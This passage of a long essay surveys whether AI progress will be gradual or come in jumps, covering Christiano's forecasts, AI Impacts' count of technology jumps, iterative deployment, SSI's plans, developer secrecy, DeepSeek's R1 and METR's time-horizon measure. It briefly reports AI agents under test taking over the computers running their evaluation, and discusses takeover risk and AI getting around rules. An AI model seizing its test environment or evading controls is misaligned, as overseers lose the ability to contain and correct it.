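Christiano now leads the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of making AI safe, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to the blogger thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development down. His main reason is that AI is doing more and more of the work of developing AI.

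His estimate had changed a good deal over the previous two months because of news about how well AI systems were doing at mathematics and computer science research, and evidence from Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about the pace of work inside Anthropic. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that METR estimated the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Christiano told Patel that his most obvious mistake over the years had been to expect progress to be slower than it was.

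Christiano was just as blunt in the Hinton Lectures, three talks he gave the same month. He opens *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) by saying that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%. He calls such numbers subjective because no quantitative model or set of past cases can supply them.

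A trend can get steeper without a jump, so none of this requires a discontinuity. thezvi summarises Christiano as saying that we could get ten years of AI progress in one year. Someone who checked on AI once a year would see that as a jump nine years ahead of schedule, while someone at the company who checked every week might see only small improvements. Christiano sees very little chance that such a transition would look smooth.

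His forecast fits awkwardly with his own economic test. World output has been growing by a few percent a year, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled output within a year or two, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first. That would be a fast takeoff by the 2018 definition, even if capability had risen without sudden jumps. The gradual view can therefore be right about capability but wrong about the economy, and this becomes more likely the sooner superintelligence arrives.

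### How often technology has jumped

Christiano's argument is about how developers behave. The history of technology is a separate check on its conclusion. If most technologies improve without large jumps, AI probably will too, unless it is unusual. AI Impacts set out to count the large jumps in that history.

Researchers at AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed to have advanced suddenly, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from others, some prompted by a bounty. They then chose measures for which they could find historical data. They examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to superconductors. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had a jump of a century or more. They counted 88 jumps of at least ten years, from 63 events. Only ten events caused a robust jump of more than a century.

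Some of the jumps were very large. Before 1858, a message could cross the Atlantic only as fast as a ship, and the first telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead of the earlier trend. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the height of the tallest structure ever built, because that record had risen slowly over thousands of years.

On average, large robust jumps accounted for about 14 percent of the total progress in a trend. The rest came from smaller steps or from jumps too uncertain to count as robust.

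The kind of measure made a big difference. AI Impacts distinguished between features, which are only part of what people want from a technology, and measures of performance, which come close to its purpose. The size of a ship is a feature, and the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day is a measure of performance.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump of 10 years or more | Trends with a jump of 100 years or more |
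|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products, such as the height of buildings | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as the intensity of light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Performance of products, such as cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other kinds | 8 | 1 | 1 |

This roughly fits Christiano's argument. If many people are working to improve something, they should find most of the intermediate steps. Large jumps should be more common in qualities that few people were trying to maximise, or that a builder could increase by spending more. But six trends are very few, and the count of zero could easily change. Two cotton-cleaning devices, from 1747 and 1788, look like jumps of over a thousand years each. AI Impacts suspects that they look so large only because the records of earlier machines are poor. The table seems to leave both devices out.

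Nuclear weapons illustrate the same difference. They brought a leap in energy per unit of weight, which matters a great deal when aircraft have to carry the bombs. They did not clearly bring a leap in cost-effectiveness, although AI Impacts calls the evidence on cost weak. Similarly, a new AI system might be far more capable than any before it but cost so much to run that, for most purposes, customers would be no better off. It could still be decisive for the few who needed that capability at any price.

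The survey includes two trends from AI. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program on one long-running list never jumped by ten or more years' worth of progress at once. Image recognition accuracy also made no jump that large in 2012, when AlexNet, the neural network that helped to start the boom in deep learning, entered the ImageNet competition, though AlexNet did change many researchers' minds about which methods worked.

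AlexNet is also a weak test, because the competition had only two earlier years of data. An error rate cannot fall below zero, which limits the size of any jump. If a program mislabels 25 percent of images and the rate has been falling by 2.5 points a year, a perfect program one year later would be a jump of only nine years. AI Impacts partly addressed this by also measuring the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, which have no such limit, and still found no jump above ten years.

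### How far to trust the count

AI Impacts picked trends that it thought likely to contain jumps, so jumps should be rarer in technology as a whole. It suggests treating its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. That bound isn't enough to determine how likely a jump in AI is, because AI may be one of the technologies that jump. The figures could also be too low, because the researchers studied some trends over only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

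Poor early data can produce false jumps. For book production, the researchers had one figure for every fifty or hundred years, so a rise over several decades could look like a single leap. Choosing the trend line also takes judgement, as with the Royal Navy's ships. AI Impacts warns that the collection probably contains many minor errors.

For AI, the larger difficulty is the ten-year cutoff. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate how fast "effective compute" is growing, a measure that combines the amount of computing hardware with how efficiently software uses it. They estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and software becomes about 3 times as efficient. Multiplying the three gives a yearly growth factor of 11.25, which they round down to 10.

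At that rate, ten years of progress means ten billion times as much effective compute, and hardly anyone expects one invention to achieve that. A two-year jump would be a hundredfold gain, which could be more than enough to disrupt a safety plan, but AI Impacts would not have counted it. The historical record is therefore good evidence against AI leaping decades ahead, but it provides little evidence about jumps of a year or two, which a developer or government would be more likely to face.

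The sources of software efficiency gains also give some support to the gradual view. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains to many small changes and a smaller share to breakthroughs such as the transformer. This conflicts with MIT FutureTech's finding that scale-dependent innovations account for most of the gains, though the benefits of those innovations also came gradually.

One reason AGI might still be an exception to the historical pattern is that software is easy to copy. Once a developer has one AGI, it can soon run thousands, and the world's supply of intelligence might leap. AI Impacts replies that the same is true of all software. When a company releases a better music player, millions of copies can spread at once, but each replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying makes an existing jump larger but doesn't create one, so it would matter greatly if the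 first AGI had no close predecessor, and very little if the same machines had been running something nearly as good the week before.

A new technology can also start high on some measure. The first aeroplane, for example, was already about 40 feet wide. AGI might similarly begin with a large amount of some economically important quality that no earlier machine had. But AI Impacts argues that if that quality were so valuable, it should also cause a jump in something people had measured for years, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The group could not think of a technology that had started high on a measure that mattered. It is not convinced that AGI will be unusual, but it considers the question open.

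### OpenAI's change of mind

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) says the company used to see the development of AGI as a discontinuous moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

OpenAI based its release policy, which it calls iterative deployment, on the expectation of continuous progress. If progress is continuous, the present model resembles the next one, so the company can learn about real misuse by releasing it, and society gets time to adapt. If a leap is coming instead, experience with today's models teaches little about the model that will matter, and the best preparation is to practise by handling weak models with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld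 for fear of misuse. According to OpenAI, people who expected a leap thought the launch of ChatGPT harmed safety, while those who expected continuity saw it as a chance to learn.

OpenAI allows that it may one day have models too dangerous for general release, and that it might then restrict them to trusted users or release only the tools the models invent. The public would then no longer see every step, even if the steps stayed small.

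Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which speaks only for its author. The response points out that "continuous" usually means in line with the past trend, so the word conveys very little about speed. OpenAI also expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. The author finds this reasonable, but thinks such a change depends on new processes, such as AI systems improving AI, and so cannot come from simply extending past trends. Predicting an upheaval also does not make it safe.

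According to the reply, OpenAI predicts centuries of change within a few years. This slightly overstates OpenAI's claim, which is that the transformation will start within a few years, without saying how long it will take. The criticism of the release policy still holds, because learning from each model works only if there is time to apply the lesson. If a flaw takes six months to show up in ordinary use and a new model comes out every two months, three more models will be in use before anyone learns of the flaw, however small the differences between them.

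The reply also questions whether the next step on a smooth curve is safe. OpenAI hopes that more capable AI will help work out how to control superintelligence, but an AI system that could do that might also be capable of causing a catastrophe. Nobody knows how far apart those two levels of ability are. If they are close together, developers making steady progress will pass both in quick succession.

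### AGI as no milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers who regard AI as a "normal technology", also forecast gradual change, but for a different reason. They argued in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone, because AI changes the world only as fast as people adopt it. In their view, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

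Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and it had an immediate effect on the war. AGI would be much harder to recognise. When OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and use other tools while reasoning, some commentators already called it a kind of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much better version of the same design, which could beat any person at chess by downloading a chess program. It would satisfy some definitions of AGI, but it could not learn new skills from experience, so it would probably fail badly at many real jobs.

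Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and governments had to write new rules. Even during the Industrial Revolution, yearly economic growth averaged less than 3 percent, though it was remarkable for lasting so long. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to work that machines cannot yet do, while the value of automated tasks falls. They also doubt that one country could keep AGI to itself, because hundreds of thousands of specialists have the relevant knowledge. They conclude that people can tell which system was transformative only in retrospect.

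Their position is compatible with a sudden leap in capability. Even if a laboratory built a system far ahead of its predecessors tomorrow, adoption would still be slow. Christiano, by contrast, expects capability to rise step by step and useful systems to change the economy quickly.

Some of the wider disagreement about AI's future comes from confusing technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, treats the three separately. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines. Both dates now look late, and a change in the wording of a question could move answers by 10 to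 15 years. But the 69-year gap shows how much delay respondents expected between machines becoming able to do every job and actually doing them. Sarma and colleagues add that much disagreement remains even when people use the same definitions and data.

Slow adoption can also support the case for sudden leaps. Yudkowsky observes that cutting vaccine design from a day to an hour with AI achieves little, because design is no longer what takes the time. He infers that rules and habits will hold back weaker AI, and that the economy will look fairly normal until a system is powerful enough to get around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect delay, but they don't expect AI to escape it, because they believe people can keep control of such powerful systems since being capable is not the same as having power.

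Some effects of AI don't depend on adoption by the wider economy. A developer can use a new model in its own research immediately. Christiano also discusses an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the group of computers running their evaluation. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that employment or output will change overnight, but it gives us little reason to expect AI research or attacks on computer systems to stay slow.

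### A series of transformations

*From AGI to ASI* also rejects the idea of a single great step. It treats machine intelligence as a continuum, with human-level AGI at one point and artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system more capable than large human organisations, further along. Developers might get from AGI to ASI by scaling up existing methods, finding new ones, combining many AI agents, having AI improve AI, or several of these together. Genewein and colleagues cannot rule out that progress will keep accelerating. If it does, they think so much might follow AGI that a series of transformations across science and technology may be a better description than one change when AGI arrives. They also think it possible that AGI will be a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, or that progress will reach the limits of present methods by the end of the decade.

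Falling costs would help spread the effects of a new AI ability over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and software cut the cost of a fixed amount of AI work by at least a factor of four every year. At that minimum rate, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. So even if an ability appeared suddenly, at first only a government or a very large company could afford to use it heavily. Universities might follow a few years later, and then almost anyone. Genewein and colleagues imagine ordinary people paying a few dollars for AI runs like those that have recently settled hard mathematical problems.

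Several things could disrupt this pattern. More advanced systems might need much more computing, which would keep the newest abilities expensive. In contests such as cyber defense, a cheap model from last year may be useless against an opponent who has this year's. Tasks that still required people would hold back everything that depended on them until someone automated those tasks too.

It is uncertain how capability will respond to more effective compute, and a smooth curve could mean either steady or rapidly accelerating progress. If every equal gain in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the one before, tenfold growth in effective compute each year will bring the same modest improvement every year. If capability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, each year will bring ten times as much progress as the year before.

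## Could a developer skip stages or surprise the world?

Sharon Goldman imagined OpenAI keeping quiet for a while and then announcing that it had passed a level or two. Three different events would fit that description. A developer might build an advanced system without ever having had a weaker one, which is the only one of the three that would be a leap in capability. It might have the weaker systems but keep them private. Or it might make ordinary progress and still surprise people who had not been paying attention.

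### The car that never hands back the wheel

The best-known case of a company skipping a level on a published scale comes from driving automation. SAE International, an engineering society, grades cars from level 0 to level 5. A level 2 car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. In a level 3 car, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car needs no driver in certain areas or conditions, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere.

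Google started its self-driving project, which later became the company Waymo, in 2009. One early plan was a car that would drive itself on the highway while a person stayed ready to take over. Google lent such cars to employees and filmed them. The employees had promised to pay attention, but they played with their phones and put on makeup, and one fell asleep at highway speed. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that people found it hard to take over because they had lost track of their surroundings. Improving the car's driving didn't help, because people watched the road less as they came to trust the car. Around 2013, Google dropped the plan and aimed for a car that would never need a passenger to take over.

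This delayed the company by years. Tesla began selling Autopilot, a level 2 system, in October 2015. Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, about seven years after Google's decision, and only in part of the Phoenix area. Honda leased out the first level 3 cars in Japan a few months later, so level 4 reached the public before level 3. Level 5 still doesn't exist. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun pointed this out in November 2026, when Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived.

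Google could skip level 3 because a driverless car doesn't need to hand control to a person. A level 3 car must detect problems early enough to alert a person to take over, while a level 4 car must handle them itself, perhaps by pulling over.

But Google's cars went through every stage of driving ability, and the company didn't sell them during the long period when they were nearly good enough. For years, trained safety drivers rode in the test cars and took over when the software failed. In California, the company reported one such failure for roughly every 1,200 miles in 2015 and one for every 11,000 miles in 2018.

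OpenAI's level 5, however, requires the abilities of level 3, because an AI system that does the work of an organisation must be able to act on its own for days. A single model might still bring both levels at once. A developer could skip the weaker products, but to skip the weaker abilities it would need something like the new paradigm that Steven Byrnes expects.

### Safe Superintelligence's straight shot

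Safe Superintelligence (SSI) set out to build superintelligence without releasing any products along the way. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Fortune (2024) quoted their statement that safe superintelligence was their mission, their name and their entire product roadmap. SSI describes itself as the first "straight-shot" lab, with one goal and one product. The founders hoped to avoid product cycles and short-term commercial pressure, and to raise capability as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of it.

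Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI would do nothing else until its first product, the superintelligence, was ready. With nothing to sell until then, SSI would depend entirely on investors for money. Transformer's *Ilya Sutskever is betting on very cheap superintelligence* noted a common estimate that a computing cluster able to train AGI with existing methods would cost $100 billion or more, which SSI could hardly raise without a product plan. The article guessed that Sutskever thought he could do it for about $10 billion by finding much better algorithms.

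By November 2025 he was less sure of the plan. When Patel asked him whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He still liked the idea of staying out of a race that forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he thought superintelligence might take a long time, and he now saw a lot of value in letting the world see powerful AI. He thought reading an essay about what AI will do was very different from watching an AI system do it, and that even most people who work on AI couldn't imagine the future systems.

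Patel also objected that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safe mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he found it hard to see why superintelligence should be different. Sutskever replied that he would release it gradually even after a straight shot. "Gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan," he said, and the open question was what to release first.

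He had also come to picture the product differently, as a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that was eager and very quick to learn but didn't know much. It would go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Such a system might be unimpressive in its first week of work and far better than any person a year later. Customers would then see much of the rise in capability, because it would happen after release.

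SSI had nothing to sell, but Meta tried to buy it in 2025, and Sutskever refused. Gross left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. In July 2026, SSI and NVIDIA (2026) announced that Nvidia had invested in SSI and would help it increase its computing power about tenfold. Before investing, Nvidia got what the announcement calls rare access to SSI's closely guarded research. Sutskever said the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up". The announcement still described SSI as a straight-shot lab.

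Within weeks, people were expecting a model from SSI. Gavin Baker, whose investment firm Atreides has a stake in SSI, said on a podcast in early August that the company planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just got access to the most important model release of the year, but did not say whose it was. Later that day the AI commentator Andrew Curran passed on an unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its training ends. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology publication, concluded that these clues pointed to SSI. Andreessen Horowitz is one of SSI's investors, which would explain Casado's access if the model was SSI's.

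Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reported on 26 August that Baker expected the launch by early the following week. According to the same report, the model supposedly updates its own weights (the numbers that determine its answers) while it reads a document, but SSI itself had published nothing.

SSI does not seem to have released the model. In late October, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* described SSI's funding and goal but mentioned no model, and there was still no public sign of one in early December. If SSI's first release is a language model that falls short of superintelligence, the company will have given up the plan it announced in 2024.

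Many other startups also put research before products. Singh cites a count by The Economist of 29 "neolabs" founded over two years, which had together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent had released anything commercial. SSI's funding had reached $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. That total is not far from the $10 billion that Transformer guessed Sutskever would need. But most of these firms are young, and having no product after a year or two is normal. Few have promised to release nothing until they have superintelligence.

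Even if SSI kept its promise, the public would still see intermediate systems, because other companies would keep releasing theirs. People would compare SSI's first model with the best of those, so it would be a leap only if SSI had got well ahead of everyone else. That would require a technical advantage as well as patience.

### From private result to public product

OpenAI's reasoning models show how long a developer can know about something important before the public does. In *An Alien Mind*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that a project called RLSlow produced the first results that gave OpenAI confidence in scaling up such models in mid-2023. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. OpenAI's safety report on o1-preview and o1-mini, the first products of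 this work, is dated 12 September 2024, about fourteen months later (OpenAI, 2024).

The public did not spend all that time in the dark.

| Date | Event | Who could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | First convincing results | OpenAI researchers |
| November 2023 | News reports about a project called Q* | The public, very vaguely |
| July 2024 | OpenAI demonstrates new reasoning skills to its staff | All staff and, after a leak, the public |
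| Early August 2024 | Outside testing begins | Invited testers |
| 12 September 2024 | Release of o1-preview | Anyone with a paid ChatGPT account |

When o1-preview came out, the video review *ChatGPT o1* introduced it as the system viewers might already know as Strawberry or Q*. The reviewer still called it a step change. Viewers had known for months that something was coming, but they could not tell how good it was until they could use it.

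In mid-2023, fourteen months before releasing o1, OpenAI had evidence that a method would work but did not yet have the model itself. Outside testers received versions from different stages of training, starting about six weeks before the release, so the company was not holding back a finished model. Developers have sometimes held finished models for longer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023.

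A delay of this kind doesn't by itself make progress look sudden. Suppose a company's best model improves by 10 points a year, and the company always waits a year before releasing it. The public sees the same steady progress as the company's researchers, but a year later. If the company then releases its newest model without waiting, public scores rise by 20 points in a year instead of 10. By the formula from the first section, that is a discontinuity of one year (20/10 − 1), although nothing unusual happened inside the company. The apparent jump, measured in years of progress, equals the reduction in the delay. Google DeepMind's researchers estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 15 in fourteen months, so ending a delay of that length could look like a dramatic jump.

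A longer delay has the opposite effect, making AI seem to stall. Such delays may become more common. Pachocki writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling where necessary, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until developers share safety standards. If companies hold strong models back for safety and release them later, public progress will look flat and then leap.

Developers sometimes announce a model before most people can use it. In October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked first on a widely used index of model quality. Most people had no access to it, as thezvi complained in *AI #192*. Outsiders who want to know how far ahead a developer is therefore can't rely on release dates alone. They have to find out when the developer had a result, when it told anyone, and when it let people use the model.

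### Was DeepSeek's R1 a leap?

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day as investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips than they had thought. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any American company had suffered.

R1's capabilities followed the existing trend, catching up with the best public models but not surpassing them. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, DeepSeek reported scores of 79.8 percent for R1 and 79.2 percent for o1. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September and the full version in December.

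R1's price, however, was a discontinuity. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word), about 27 times less than the $60 OpenAI charged for o1. If the cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls fourfold each year, as Google DeepMind's researchers estimate, a 27-fold cut equals about 2.4 years of progress. OpenAI had been selling o1-preview at the same $60 only four months earlier, so the discontinuity was roughly two years.

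That figure probably overstates what DeepSeek achieved. A price includes profit, and OpenAI could charge a lot while it had little competition. Eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model that did about as well as o1 on many mathematics and programming problems, for $4.40 per million tokens. OpenAI could hardly have developed it in eleven days, so reasoning was already much cheaper to provide than o1's price suggested.

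DeepSeek had also put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, at about $5.6 million. People compared this figure with the billions that American companies were spending, but it left out staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued that V3 was roughly what one would expect from the steady fall in costs. Amodei runs a competitor and was making a case for restricting chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play R1 down. But the comparison of prices and dates also supports his view.

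DeepSeek had also made its progress public. It showed a preview of R1 in November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, and published V3 with a long technical report in December. R1 had been out for a week before the market fell in January 2025. People were surprised that a Chinese company few of them had heard of could do this so cheaply. R1 was consistent with forecasts that extended the trend in the best AI capabilities, but it contradicted the assumption that American companies were years ahead.

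### Rumours of secret breakthroughs

On the day DeepSeek released R1, many people online were speculating that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) traces these viral claims partly to vague, excited posts by OpenAI's own employees. Gwern Branwen, a well-known writer on AI, had also suggested that the company might have passed a critical threshold. Branwen thought its reasoning models could produce data for training better ones, and that a model one or two generations later might be able to automate AI research and complete the remaining work.

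Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped to raise expectations when he wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Later the same month, he wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and that people should cut their expectations a hundredfold. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that plenty of research problems remained unsolved.

The rumours had some basis. OpenAI was still testing an unreleased model, o3, which it had announced in December, and reasoning models did go on to improve quickly. But the main claim, that OpenAI had already moved far ahead of everyone else, was wrong. About twenty months later, in September 2026, Pachocki still listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's goals.

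Rumours are weak evidence of a secret breakthrough because they would circulate anyway. If there is a 90 percent chance of rumours in a month when some company has a secret breakthrough, and a 50 percent chance in a month when none does, hearing a rumour multiplies the odds of a breakthrough by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Someone who thought the probability was 5 percent should raise it to about 9 percent. These figures are invented, and judging by AI news, 50 percent is probably too low.

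Denials deserve the same treatment, because a company with a secret would probably deny it too. Altman's denial was slightly stronger evidence than most because part of it was about the next month, and everyone could soon check that no AGI had appeared.

The talk about SSI in August 2026 followed a similar course. Baker and Casado both work for firms that have invested in the company and gain if other people think highly of it. Readers could not check Casado's post, because he named neither the model nor the date. Baker gave a date, and it passed without a launch. SSI may still have a breakthrough, since a company may postpone a release for many reasons. But when a rumour includes a name, an ability and a date, outsiders can at least find out whether the person who spread it was well informed.

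Rumours can also be right. The people who wrote about Q* in late 2023 had heard of something real, but few of them could have described what OpenAI released ten months later, and some speculation at the time was wild.

### What limits secrecy

A developer's ability to hide a breakthrough depends a good deal on how much computing power the work needs. Sutskever told Patel that testing an idea takes little. Researchers built AlexNet on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. A discovery that needs so little computing power could happen in an ordinary office without anyone outside noticing. Sutskever agreed that building the best system takes far more. SSI reached that point in 2026, and to get a tenfold increase in computing power, it had to issue a press release and let Nvidia see its research.

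Pachocki sees ideas and large computers as more closely linked. He thinks researchers discover new algorithms largely in the course of scaling, and observes that important ones tend to come from people with access to a lot of computing power. If Pachocki is right, the next great idea will probably come from one of a few large companies that everyone already watches. If Sutskever is right, it could come from any of the 29 neolabs. The history Sutskever cites is good evidence that small experiments were once enough, but researchers have since had years to try the ideas that need little computing power to test.

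The need for money also leads developers to disclose information, but who receives it depends on who is investing. SSI has raised billions from private investors, who can look at its research in confidence. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks to everyone. According to thezvi's *AI #193*, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when, in November 2026, it added to its filing that it might imminently meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Outsiders would otherwise have had to rely on rumours, but the added sentence didn't give them the evidence behind the warning. Pachocki similarly refers to "internal results" that make him expect fast progress to continue, but doesn't describe them.

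Leaks are common, but many of them inform rivals and not the public. *AI #190*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical bug in October 2026. Later that month, friendly hackers testing Anthropic's security got into the company's internal messages through weaknesses in other firms' software. A real spy who managed this would have told only a sponsor, so a competitor or a foreign government might learn of a breakthrough quite early while everyone else knew nothing. By contrast, the employee who told Bloomberg about OpenAI's demonstration in 2024 informed the public. Rules that give governments access to models before release also increase the number of people who know, without necessarily informing the public.

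Competition limits how long a developer can benefit from keeping an advance secret. OpenAI had its first convincing results on reasoning models in mid-2023, and no other company released anything comparable for the next fourteen months. DeepSeek then released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI's o1-preview came out. OpenAI had hidden the model's full reasoning from users, partly to stop others from training on it, but this did not delay DeepSeek for long. The most useful information for competitors may have been that the approach worked.

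The advantage in this case therefore lasted longest while nobody knew about it, which gives developers a reason to stay quiet. They also have a reason to hurry, since a competitor might be working on the same idea and could release it first. Sutskever would not tell Patel his ideas about why people learn so much better than models do, because AI companies no longer discuss such ideas freely. But he complained in the same interview that there were more companies than ideas, and that scaling had led everyone to do the same thing. If he is right, a company with a really different idea could keep its lead longer than OpenAI did, because fewer people would be close to finding it.

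## What benchmark trends show about jumps

Test results are better evidence of a leap in capability than rumours or launch dates, but a single test soon stops being useful. At first every model fails it, and a few years later the best models answer nearly everything, so the test can rank them only in between. Researchers have therefore built two measures that can track AI for longer. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the time humans need for tasks the model can complete, and Epoch AI's index combines dozens of tests into one score.

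### METR's time horizon

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.
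2. A model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the form

chance of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50 percent. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.7, with logarithms to base 2. The model then has a 67 percent chance at a one-hour task, 33 percent at four hours and 20 percent at eight. It reaches 80 percent only on tasks of half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite an analysis of METR's data that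 found about the same fourfold gap.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. The tasks require no knowledge of a particular company or project, so METR compares them to work for a new hire or a freelancer. A model's even chance of success at two-hour tasks is an average across them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

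The first four rows below date from January 2026, when METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the interval for Claude Mythos Preview is METR's, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
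| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

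These rates depend somewhat on the choice of tasks. The January revision cut one GPT-4 estimate by 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made progress since 2023 look about 20 percent faster. Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, although a systematic timing error could more than double or halve the horizons. An error that shifts every model's horizon by the same factor would not create or hide a jump, because the ratios between models stay the same.

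In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially at tasks a computer can check but were weaker at tasks that require judgement.

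### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other measure needs no human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind it, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Their equation is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. On their scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 an ability of 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 2, the equation predicts 31 percent for GPT-4 and 79 percent for GPT-5.

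In practice only the scores are known, and a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The models can be placed on a single scale because they were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. If one model has taken only an easy test and another only a hard one, a third model's scores on both show how much harder the second test is, so the first two models can be compared.

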